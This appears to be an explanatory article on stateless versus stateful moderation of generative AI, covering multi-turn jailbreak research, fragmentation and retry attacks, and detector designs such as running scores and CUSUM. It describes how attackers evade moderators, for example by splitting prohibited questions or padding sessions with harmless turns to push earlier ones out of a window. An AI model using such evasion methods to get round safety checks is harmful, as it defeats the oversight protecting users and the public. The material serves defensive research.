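# Stateless and Stateful Content Moderation for Iterative Generative AI

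## What is the difference between stateless and stateful moderation?

Content moderation for generative AI means checking what people ask a model to produce and what it produces. A company that runs a chatbot or image generator uses software to check requests and outputs against its rules, which prohibit material such as sexual images of children or instructions for making a weapon. A request is one call to the model, such as a chat message or an edit instruction with the image it applies to. A request and the model's response make a turn, and a connected series of turns by one user on one task makes a session.

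Stateless moderation judges each request or output only by its own content, while stateful moderation also uses earlier requests to judge a new one. The two are equivalent for a single question but differ when people refine earlier results, which is how a lot of work with generative AI tools gets done.

A designer making a poster for a season of war films might ask an image generator for a darker sky, then smoke, then a historically correct helmet, and make ten edits before the poster is ready to print. This is normal use. Google's *Generate & edit images using Gemini (aka "Nano Banana")*, a guide for developers, lists adjusting an image through conversation among the standard features. A moderation system that treated a long series of small changes as suspicious in itself would flag many people like this designer.

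### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a full moderation pipeline for an image generator. Suppose the designer next asks for "more smoke behind the soldier" and attaches the current version of the poster. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, the system refuses it before the image generator receives anything. A separate safety model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the purpose of a prompt, then examines the text and the attached image. The system also analyses the text and image together. For example, a photo of a politician is acceptable, and an instruction to put the person in the picture in handcuffs may be too, but combining them produces a fake image of the politician's arrest.

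If the request passes, the generator makes the new poster, and the safety model checks it before the designer sees it, because the same instruction can produce quite different pictures. OpenAI tested the whole pipeline with prompts it wrote to elicit forbidden images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless image, 21.9% ended in a block, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the system failed to stop. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so these are not everyday failure rates. OpenAI also counted results by prompt, so the figures don't show how well the pipeline works over a chain of ten edits.

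Besides blocking a request, a system can allow it, allow it with a warning, or flag it for a person to review. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to a free moderation model that developers can build into their products, leaves that choice to the developer. The model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. The score measures the model's confidence that the category applies, not how bad the content is. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which isn't. The poster could easily score about the same.

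How an operator responds to such a score matters a lot to people doing harmless work. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago analysed the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. Users mostly thought the tools were good at stopping plainly malicious content. But fiction writers complained that violence in historical and fantasy stories was blocked, and some users found that identical requests were treated differently. The researchers recommend warnings instead of outright blocks where possible.

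### What a judgement can rest on

The narrowest basis for a moderation decision is the request alone. The moderator reads the current instruction, any attached image and the output, and doesn't need to store anything after it decides. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes such a model, which takes text and images and returns flags and scores. Its listed inputs don't include the user's identity or earlier activity. Microsoft's Azure cloud service likewise runs its filters while processing each prompt, and the classifier models keep no prompts or outputs. However, many requests in the middle of a session, such as "Same again, but closer", mean very little by themselves.

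A moderator that uses the conversation reads the earlier turns as well, ideally both sides of them. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, put the difference into notation. A stateless score g(tᵢ) depends only on the current turn tᵢ, meaning the user's input and the model's response. A stateful score G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) depends on the same turn given everything earlier in the session S. Each has its own threshold, the score above which the system acts: τ for single turns and θ for the session. The cases that interest them are harmful sessions in which g stays below τ at every turn while G reaches θ at some point, because acceptable turns have added up to something prohibited. The two scores don't require two different pieces of software. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), for instance, *Jailbreak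 Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026)

 compares one detector's results on the current turn alone with its results on all the user's turns so far. As for storage, a moderator that uses the conversation may need none, provided that the conversation arrives with the request.

An image or file can also have a history separate from any conversation. Its lineage is the record of which earlier images, files and edits it came from. Suppose the designer downloads the sixth version of the poster, closes the session, and uploads the file to a new one. The new session doesn't include the earlier conversation, but the file may still contain its lineage. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such records. A signed record called a manifest lists an image's "ingredients" and gives each one of three labels: `parentOf`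 for an earlier version that someone opened and edited, `componentOf` for a piece of a composite, and `inputTo` for a prompt or starting image that someone gave to a generative model.

To use lineage, a moderator has to read these records along with the image, and somebody has to store them, either inside the file or in an outside repository. Social media platforms and other software often strip records out of files. An invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the image can then link it to a copy of its records in a repository, if the creator chose to put one there. C2PA built the standard to tell people where an image came from. Participation is voluntary, so a moderator can't assume the chain is complete. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to the output of ChatGPT Images 2.5, but its system card presents them as a provenance tool, separate from the moderation pipeline.

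The widest basis for a moderation decision is the record of a user's or customer's account across sessions. The provider must store at least an identifier and a tally of past flags, since it can't rely on users to supply their own record of violations. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI scores patterns by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as with repeated attempts to get round a model's rules. Automated or human review follows, and Microsoft can suspend a customer in serious cases. The data behind those patterns includes the flags that classifiers put on individual prompts and outputs, so a stateful judgement about an account can rest largely on many stateless ones.

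An account often belongs to a business with thousands of users, so punishing the account can affect users who did nothing wrong. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user, hashed so that it doesn't reveal an email address. OpenAI can then block one user without blocking the rest of the business. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI also tells developers to associate every upload with a user, which links a file's history to that user's history.

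### Two meanings of "state"

The word "stateless" is common in technical documentation, where it usually describes the model or its programming interface (API) rather than moderation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the API is stateless by default, so the client (the app on the user's side) sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot built this way can refer to earlier messages only because the app resends them with each new one.

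A stateless API can be used with stateful moderation. In transcript moderation, the moderator receives the whole conversation with each request, uses it to judge the newest message, and then discards everything.

A stateful API can also have stateless moderation. Google's *Interactions API*, which Google has recommended for all new projects since June 2026, stores requests by default, for 55 days on the paid tier. The client can send just the new message and the ID of the previous interaction, and Google's server looks up the rest. A filter that examined only the new message would still be stateless, even with the full history stored on the same company's servers. OpenAI's Responses API can store conversations in a similar way, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The kind of moderation a product has depends on what the moderator reads,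 so it can't be determined from the API's design alone.

One weakness of transcript moderation is that the client supplies the transcript and can change it. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can write the earlier assistant messages in a request themselves instead of using replies from its model, Claude. There are good reasons to do this, but it means a transcript can contain replies the model never gave, and a client can also leave turns out. A history that the provider recorded itself is harder to tamper with.

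The other limit is the end of the session. If someone spreads ten related requests over ten new conversations, no moderator can connect them unless someone keeps information from each conversation. That is difficult under zero data retention (ZDR), where the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra checks on individual requests for ZDR customers. It also warns that OpenAI may limit their access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, which suggests that OpenAI keeps some kind of tally after discarding the prompts.

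### Counting the mistakes

Every moderator misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones. The invented counts below are for 10,000 sessions, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here only 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

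Seven out of ten flags in this example are against innocent people, despite a false-positive rate of only 2%, because harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones. If the same moderator checked 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless sessions, it would flag 4,000 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, and its precision would rise to almost 98%. Research datasets often have a mix closer to this second case than to real traffic, so precision in a test is a poor guide to precision in use unless the share of harmful cases is similar.

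Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless sessions but misses more harmful ones, and lowering it does the opposite. The best threshold can also change over time. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores when it upgrades the moderation model.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without picking a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC can mislead if the test is too easy. Mishra and colleagues found that every harmful session in the CoSafe collection of conversations had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn. A detector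 that only counted turns would score 1.0 on CoSafe, but it would also flag the poster designer by the third edit.

Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per request or per session. Suppose a stateless moderator has a 2% false-positive rate per request. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over the designer's ten edits would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Ten versions of one poster resemble each other, so the mistakes would probably cluster, and the true figure would fall between 2% and 18%.

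## How can a series of acceptable requests end in a violation?

A session can break a rule even though every turn in it looks fine by itself. Mishra and colleagues call this conversational risk accumulation. To define it, they add one symbol to the stateless score g, the stateful score G and their thresholds τ and θ: y(S), which is 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A session S qualifies when

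- y(S) = 1,
- maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ, and
- maxᵢ G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some stateful score G.

The condition on g depends on the moderator as well as the conversation. A more accurate turn-level classifier would score some of those turns above τ, and the session would no longer meet the condition. The condition on G is very easy to meet because the definition doesn't limit false positives, so even a score that flagged every session would meet it.

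Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that even a perfect turn-level classifier couldn't stop a series of acceptable requests from ending in a violation. They describe a filter as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a set P of permissible texts and replaces it otherwise. A user who knows how the parts of a prohibited text fit together can ask for each part in a separate conversation. If every part is in P, the filter correctly passes them all, and the user can then assemble the prohibited text. Better training can't fix this, because the filter made no mistake. The provider could shrink P to exclude the parts, but they may be ordinary pieces of computer code that many people need. The argument assumes that the user can assemble the parts.

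### Five types of accumulation

Mishra and colleagues sort such sessions into five types, which may overlap. Suppose a school's chatbot tutor is allowed to explain books and comment on drafts but not to write graded essays.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines fragmentation as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal, though no single request does. For example, a student asks for a thesis about *Frankenstein*, then for a sentence to introduce it, then for a quotation and a line of comment. After a dozen requests, the student pastes the pieces together and has an essay.

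In behavioural conditioning, the student asks for the whole essay and the tutor refuses. The student then asks for a hint, then a longer hint, then a "sample" paragraph, each request only slightly bigger than the last one the tutor granted. The warning sign is that refusals get rarer as the session goes on.

Intent drift can happen without a plan, as when a student who sincerely wanted to understand chapter three ends up, an hour later, collecting paragraphs to hand in. Context poisoning is more deliberate. The student pastes in a note, written to look like the teacher's instructions, that the assignment isn't graded, and the tutor relies on it in later answers. Aggregation leakage involves a different rule, which forbids helping people track down private individuals. The tutor mentions a teacher's neighbourhood in one answer, her gym in another and when her Tuesday classes end in a third.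 Anyone who reads all three can guess where she will be on Tuesday evening.

Depending on the type of series, a moderator may need to check the history for the other fragments, the earlier refusals, the original request, the source of the note, or the facts already given out.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested fragmentation with fifty multiple-choice biosecurity questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. A weaker model without safeguards split each question into several harmless-looking ones, sent those to a stronger model, and used the replies to pick an answer. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly, because it refused most of them. With the split questions, the success rate was 45% to 51%, depending on the splitting method.

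Some of that is lucky guessing, as in any multiple-choice test. But splitting did worse than asking directly on permitted questions, where there was no refusal to get around. The pieces of prohibited questions were also hard to recognise. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, distinguished them from pieces of permitted questions with an AUROC of only 0.60.

### Repeated attempts

People can also get prohibited output by asking again and again. Models usually generate their outputs partly at random, so a request that fails once may work later. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

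1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten tries, 50% after 69 and 87% after 200. This mechanism is separate from the five types because most of the tries may score well above τ. A stateless moderator could block 199 tries and miss the 200th, which would contain no sign of the earlier ones.

A p of 1% is realistic, since it is close to the 1.09% failure rate in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5. But that rate is an average over many prompts, so it shouldn't be used as p in the formula. Suppose half of the prompts succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, so that the average is still 1%. After 200 tries at each prompt, only about 49% of the prompts will have worked, rather than the 87% the formula gives for a p of 1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of pattern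 in data on 159 harmful prompts. Success on each prompt followed the formula, but for most models the average rose more slowly because a few prompts almost never worked.

The tries may not be independent either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that they have to differ, because if a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 200 identical tries are no more likely to succeed than one. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated method refined its requests in rounds, and 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 came in the first round. This doesn't prove that later tries are weaker on any given request, since the easy requests drop out first, but a limit on the number of rounds would have come too late to prevent about half of the successes.

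### When checking the output is enough

If the student's last message gets the tutor to write a complete essay, a good check on that answer alone can catch it, however long the lead-up was. A turn in Mishra and colleagues' notation includes the model's response, so g should exceed τ on that turn, and the session shouldn't count as accumulation. Many multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to obtain prohibited output over several turns, end this way.

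Moderation that misses a gradual attack may seem to need more of the conversation's history when it actually needs to check the model's responses. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran a detector on the user messages from 149 successful jailbreaks by Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. Scoring each message separately gave an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. Scoring all of a user's messages together gave 0.32, so ordinary conversations tended to score higher than the attacks. The harmful material was typically in the responses, which the detector did not read.

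However, an output check works only if the output is visibly prohibited. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a model can encode its answers in any way the user can reverse, a filter that reads only outputs must allow everything or nothing, because any innocent text could be an encoded version of a prohibited one. The only sign of the violation may be an earlier message that asked for the encoding.

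Early requests can also leave a user's intent unclear. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, describe two conversations that spend four turns on preventing vehicle theft. In the fifth, one user begins to turn the earlier answers into a description of weaknesses to exploit, while the other continues to ask about prevention. Their stateful system gave both conversations a risk of at most 0.11 through the fourth turn, then raised the harmful one to 0.85. The history became useful when a later turn drew on it. A moderator that blocked the harmful conversation based on its first four turns would have blocked the harmless one too.

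Sometimes the final output contains nothing objectionable. Brown and colleagues cite a case in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as honest applicants do. An account that had produced applications under five names would be more suspicious than any single letter.

AI agents can send emails and run programs, so waiting for the final result can also be too slow. For each harmful task, Pramod and colleagues mark a window that starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, when the agent emails stolen data to an attacker. A flag at message 71 would be correct but too late, because nobody can recall the data.

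### What the jailbreak studies measured

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), a dataset that researchers still use. Experienced testers tried to get 240 harmful behaviours out of protected models through an ordinary chat window. Each tester had 30 minutes per behaviour, and up to three could try the same one. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks, and 92% of the successes took more than one turn. The dataset contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts, an average of about five each.

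Li and colleagues tested the models' own resistance without a separate moderation model, so these numbers don't measure what a moderator would have missed. They counted a jailbreak as successful only after human reviewers and a classifier had confirmed that the model produced the harmful behaviour. Something close to an output check therefore did recognise these jailbreaks, although it was looking for a behaviour known in advance.

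In MHJ, too, only about a fifth of the conversations (109 of 537) rely mainly on turns that seem harmless in isolation, according to the tactic counts that Sheta and colleagues give. Another 146 are direct requests, and 156 hide the harmful content in harmless material. The 109 may be an undercount, because testers picked one main tactic per conversation.

Spreading a request over several turns may not help an attacker much by itself. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content had an average success rate of 21.0% in one turn and 24.1% over several. Results differed widely between models, however. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked in one.

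Later work has reported bigger effects. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that success rises with the number of turns, and *TRACE* (2026) cites near-perfect success rates for recent automated methods. The repeated-attempts formula may explain some of this, since a longer attack gets more chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

An attack's success also depends heavily on the target model. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson gave an automated attacker called X-Teaming five turns to elicit each of 159 harmful behaviours. It succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B in 80.5% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 13.8%. Five more turns on the failed cases raised the figure for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.0%.

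### How far back a moderator must look

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much of an attack's history is still necessary once someone has found an attack that works. They took successful attacks by two automated methods, deleted the earliest user messages, and ran the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new responses. The effective horizon H is the smallest number of final messages that gets the attack as far as before:

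H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }

Here v is the score that an automated judge gave the original attack, ṽₖ is the score with only the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as a match. For attacks of three to five turns, H averaged roughly 50% to 60% of the original length. In the largest test, of 111 successful five-turn attacks, H averaged 51%, or between two and three messages. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

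For attacks like these, the messages that produce the harmful answer are usually recent, so a moderator that reads the last few turns and the response has the most important material. But someone who has found a working attack can often repeat it in a new session with a shorter lead-up, which gives a moderator less build-up to notice.

The evidence is narrow, however. None of these attacks had more than five turns. The deleted messages may have been essential for discovering the later ones, and a moderator in a live session sees the whole search, including failed attempts. Some of the measured horizons may also be too short, because each attack was replayed at several lengths and any replay could have succeeded by chance. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get firmer estimates. They also trained a defence using feedback from only a few later turns for each decision. After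 they adjusted its threshold, it did almost as well as with feedback from the entire conversation. But that defence still read the whole dialogue, so the experiment doesn't show that a moderator can work from only part of it.

Other studies suggest that looking further back can help. When Lin and colleagues removed the long-term part of their system's memory, the share of violations it warned about in advance fell from 88.3% to 80.8%, and false alarms rose from 12.3% to 18.3%. More history isn't always better, though. Sheta and colleagues got their best results on MHJ from single messages with one model and from the full set of user messages with another.

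Fragmented tasks can easily exceed a short window. Pramod and colleagues used harmful tasks with between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. Brown and colleagues tried a moderator that read a user's most recent queries, up to a limit of just under a hundred. It worked well when about half of the queries were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in enough harmless queries to push the earlier harmful ones out of the window.

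A moderator that checks only a fixed number of recent messages, however large, can miss requests split into fragments, personal facts collected slowly, or patient retrying, because a user can always add harmless messages until the important ones are no longer checked. To catch these, the moderator has to keep some information from much further back, such as the most suspicious requests or a count of refusals, but it doesn't have to keep every message.

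## How does a moderator keep track of a conversation, and what does it cost to run?

The simplest way for a moderator to use the conversation history is transcript moderation, which means rereading the whole conversation at every turn. Any moderation model that accepts long enough text can do this. It requires processing a lot of text, though, and most other designs are meant to avoid that.

### Re-reading the whole transcript

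Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cost of running a model depends mainly on how many tokens it processes. Suppose every turn contains L tokens. A stateless moderator reads each turn once, so a session of n turns costs nL tokens. A moderator that starts from the beginning each time reads L tokens at the first turn, 2L at the second, and so on up to nL:

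L + 2L + … + nL = L · n(n + 1)/2

A moderator that re-reads the whole conversation at every turn processes 105,000 tokens over 20 turns of 500 tokens each, compared with 10,000 if it reads each turn only once. Over n turns of equal length, re-reading processes (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens, which is 10.5 times as many at 20 turns and 50.5 times as many at 100.

Each token also takes more computation in a long transcript. Most language models use attention, a step that compares the tokens in a text with each other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Together they contain 6,144 tokens, which need 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons in every layer of the model.

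The delay may still be tolerable for ordinary chats. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) timed three moderation models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The models took 43 to 125 milliseconds per turn, which a user would hardly notice. However, the paper also reports 1,430 milliseconds for the slowest model, Granite Guardian, which would be annoying on every message, and doesn't explain the difference.

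Caching removes most of the repeated work. The transcript at turn 20 begins with the transcript from turn 19, so a server that kept its intermediate results for that text can load them and process only the new turn. With a perfect cache, the moderator in the example processes 10,000 new tokens and loads results for the other 95,000. If loading a token costs a tenth as much as processing it (an invented price), the session costs as much as processing 19,500 tokens, which is about twice the stateless cost instead of ten times.

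Real caches miss sometimes. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) reports hit rates of 85% to 95% for conversations with providers such as Gemini, but it measured them by asking chat models several questions about the same conversation, which makes hits more likely. If a user returns to a session after lunch, the server may have deleted the cached results, and the moderator then has to process the whole transcript again.

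The other common way to reduce token use is a sliding window, in which the moderator reads only the last few turns, so token use per turn stops growing. With a window of five turns, the 20-turn session uses 45,000 tokens. A patient user can evade a window, as the previous section explained, but a short window doesn't always hurt detection. The four language models that Albrethsen and colleagues tested did at least as well with the last five turns as with the whole conversation.

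A window makes a cache less useful, because a cache of this kind works only if the text begins the same way as before. Once the window is full, the oldest turn drops out at every step, so the beginning changes. With a five-turn window and a cache, the moderator would process about 40,000 new tokens, four times as many as with a cache and the full transcript. An operator with a good cache may therefore pay less to process the full transcript than a five-turn window.

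### Keeping a running score

A moderator can also score each turn once and carry a single number forward. Let sₜ be the stateless score of turn t, and let the running score be

Rₜ = 0.8 · Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ, with R₀ = 0.

At every turn, the system reduces the running total R by a fifth, then adds the new score. It acts when R reaches 1.0. In the invented session below, a stateless moderator with a threshold of 0.5 would allow every turn.

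| Turn | Turn score s | Running score R | Score above baseline G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.11 | 0.47 |

The running score passes 1.0 at turn 5. Updating the score takes almost no more computation than stateless moderation, since it adds only one multiplication and one addition per turn.

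But it also flags people who only discuss a mildly sensitive subject. If every turn scores s, the running score climbs towards s/(1 − 0.8), or 5s. A harmless session that scores 0.22 every turn therefore climbs towards 1.1 and passes the 1.0 threshold at turn 11. The designer of the war film poster could easily have a session like that. Raising the threshold to 1.2 would avoid flagging the designer, but the system would then miss the five-turn session in the table.

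A better fix is to subtract the score that harmless sessions usually get. The last column of the table uses the rule

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

with a baseline k of 0.22. The designer's score now stays at zero however long the session lasts, while the other session reaches 0.47, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It depends on a baseline that fits the users. On a site for war films, where a normal turn might score 0.3, a baseline of 0.22 would bring the false alarms back.

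*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect jailbreaks. A small network computes a risk score r for each turn from a language model's internal state. The system converts r to log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to the running total. If the total is high but still below the threshold, the system simulates eight three-turn continuations from typical attack messages and eight from typical harmless messages. It raises an early alarm if there is a large difference between how far the two sets raise the total.

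The simulation runs only in these unclear cases and adds less than 100 milliseconds. Because of it, an alarm can depend partly on messages the user never sent. The risk scores also come from the internal state of a model with 7 billion parameters, so the method adds little computation only if the operator is already running that model.

Averaging the turn scores doesn't work because an average can't be higher than its largest term, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, the same as one such turn, and will never reach a threshold of 0.7 even if the later turns get more weight. Corll instead starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, plus bonuses for different kinds of suspicious phrase, steadily rising scores and repetition. Four turns in a row at 0.5 then score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95.

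Corll's turn scores come from lists of phrases, so the system never has to call a language model, but it can't detect attacks written in innocent language. The bonus for repetition is also risky, because people who use image generators often paste in the same long prompt repeatedly with a few words changed. The bonus applies when each of at least three consecutive messages closely resembles the one before, and at 0.7 it is enough to block a request by itself.

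Padding a session with harmless messages affects each of these scores differently. In the first formula, a turn that scored 0.4 contributes only about 0.04 after ten more turns. CUSUM's total can fall even faster. After turn 4 in the table, two harmless turns scoring 0.02 each would bring G from 0.29 back to zero. Corll's formula keeps the highest score permanently, but the share of suspicious turns falls. If four turns at 0.5 are spread over a session of twenty, the total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.59, and the session passes.

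A running score also can't help if harmful and harmless turns get the same scores. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested this on AI agents, with an attacker's instructions spread over several steps of a task. The baseline was about 0.43 and the turn threshold 0.50, so a step that stayed below the threshold could add at most 0.07 to the total. In tasks that involved copying code repositories, the planted steps scored slightly above the baseline and the total grew. In a wider set of tasks, the detector gave nearly every action about 0.42, harmful or not, and the planted steps added exactly zero. Only four attacks in the first set and three in the second got as far as this comparison, so the study is weak evidence about how often CUSUM works, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on the sample.

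### Tracking three signals

A single risk score can't show why a session looks dangerous. Mishra and colleagues compute three signals instead, aimed at different types of accumulation.

The first is drift from the user's opening intent. An embedding model converts text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Let e₀ be the vector for what the user said they wanted and eₜ the vector for a summary of the conversation at turn t. The drift is

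S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if the topic hasn't changed, about 1 if the new topic is unrelated, and at most 2. The student who collects an essay on *Frankenstein* piece by piece would score close to 0, since every piece is about *Frankenstein*.

The second signal measures how much sensitive information the model has given out. The system extracts people, organisations and places from each response and records which facts about them have come up. Each fact has a weight: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For each person or organisation k, w_k is the total weight of the facts disclosed so far, w_k^max is the total if everything came out, and a_k is the share of the listed facts disclosed. The signal is

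S₂(t) = Σ w_k · a_k² / Σ w_k^max.

Squaring a_k makes the signal grow slowly at first and quickly towards the end. Suppose the system tracks six facts about the teacher whose movements the school's chatbot tutor revealed: name, employer and job (public), neighbourhood and timetable (confidential), and contact details (restricted). The maximum weight is 0.90. After the three public facts, S₂ is 0.15 × 0.5²/0.90, or about 0.04. The neighbourhood raises it to 0.17 and the timetable to 0.42. The two confidential facts have the same weight, but the second adds almost twice as much because the profile is more complete by then.

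The third signal rises when the model refuses less often than before. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model refused or hedged at turn i and 0 if it complied. The system fits a straight line to c over a window of six turns and reverses the sign of its slope:

S₃(t) = −slope(c).

Three refusals followed by three answers give a slope of −0.26 and so an S₃ of 0.26. The signal means little until it has several turns of data. It is also 0 for a model that never refuses, because its refusal rate cannot fall. The reference software uses a list of keywords to identify refusals. Mishra and colleagues compared its refusal labels with those of Llama Guard 3 on 200 turns and found that the two agreed only 11.5% of the time.

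To combine the signals, the system first puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. It halves S₁ and caps the result at 1, and it passes S₃ through an S-shaped function σ, with a constant κ that sets how steep the curve is. The default combination is

CRA(t) = 0.35 · S₁/2 + 0.45 · S₂ + 0.20 · σ(κS₃),

where CRA stands for conversational risk accumulation. The system issues a warning at 0.45. Since σ(0) is 0.5, a session with no drift, no disclosures and no refusals already scores 0.10. The teacher's case would score about 0.29 if the topic and refusal rate hadn't changed, even though S₂ is more than twice its own separate warning level of 0.20. A weighted sum has much the same weakness as an average: one strong signal gets lost among weak ones.

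In tests, the default weights did only slightly better than chance. Mishra and colleagues use the sum to help explain warnings, and use a small neural network called CRA-Net for detection. At each turn, CRA-Net receives the three signals and five other measurements, including the response's length and an ordinary stateless filter's score. It can learn that a little drift matters more when sensitive facts are also accumulating. Because its inputs include the turn number, it could also learn to treat long sessions as harmful. To discourage this, the training penalises the network if the session's length can be inferred from its internal state.

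CRA-Net takes about 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, so nearly all the delay comes from computing the signals. On an ordinary processor, computing them took 73 milliseconds per turn in eight-turn sessions, 407 in 32-turn sessions and 1,743 in 128-turn sessions. The time grows because the reference software recomputes the signals over the whole conversation at each turn. The formulas require only one new embedding, an update to the list of facts and a slope over a few values for each new turn, so a more careful implementation should take roughly the same time at turn 128 as at turn 8.

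### Compressing the turns

Instead of choosing the signals by hand, developers can train a network to decide what to remember. DeepContext, from the security company Highflame, keeps a state hₜ made of thousands of numbers. A language model that is small by current standards turns each user message into a vector eₜ, and a recurrent network, which is a network that feeds its own last state back in, updates the state:

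hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a proposed new state, and ⊙ multiplies number by number. This update resembles the running score, except that the old score always shrank by a fifth. In DeepContext, the network computes zₜ from the new message and the old state, so it can keep one number in the state almost unchanged for fifty turns and replace another immediately. The final classifier takes eₜ as well as hₜ as input, because a plainly harmful message after a long harmless conversation might barely change the state.

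The size of the state and the work per turn stay the same however long the session gets. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds per turn on both a large GPU and a much cheaper one, and 474 milliseconds on a free cloud computer without a GPU. But everything the system keeps from earlier turns has to fit into the state. If a message at turn 3 seemed unimportant and becomes significant at turn 30, the system can't reread it.

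Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that keeps more detail. A language model with 278 million parameters first encodes each message separately as one summary vector plus one vector per token. A smaller network then compares the summaries of all the messages, which lets it find patterns such as a return to a subject the moderated model had refused to discuss. It can also look up the individual tokens of any message, for example to check the exact wording of a request that has become relevant again.

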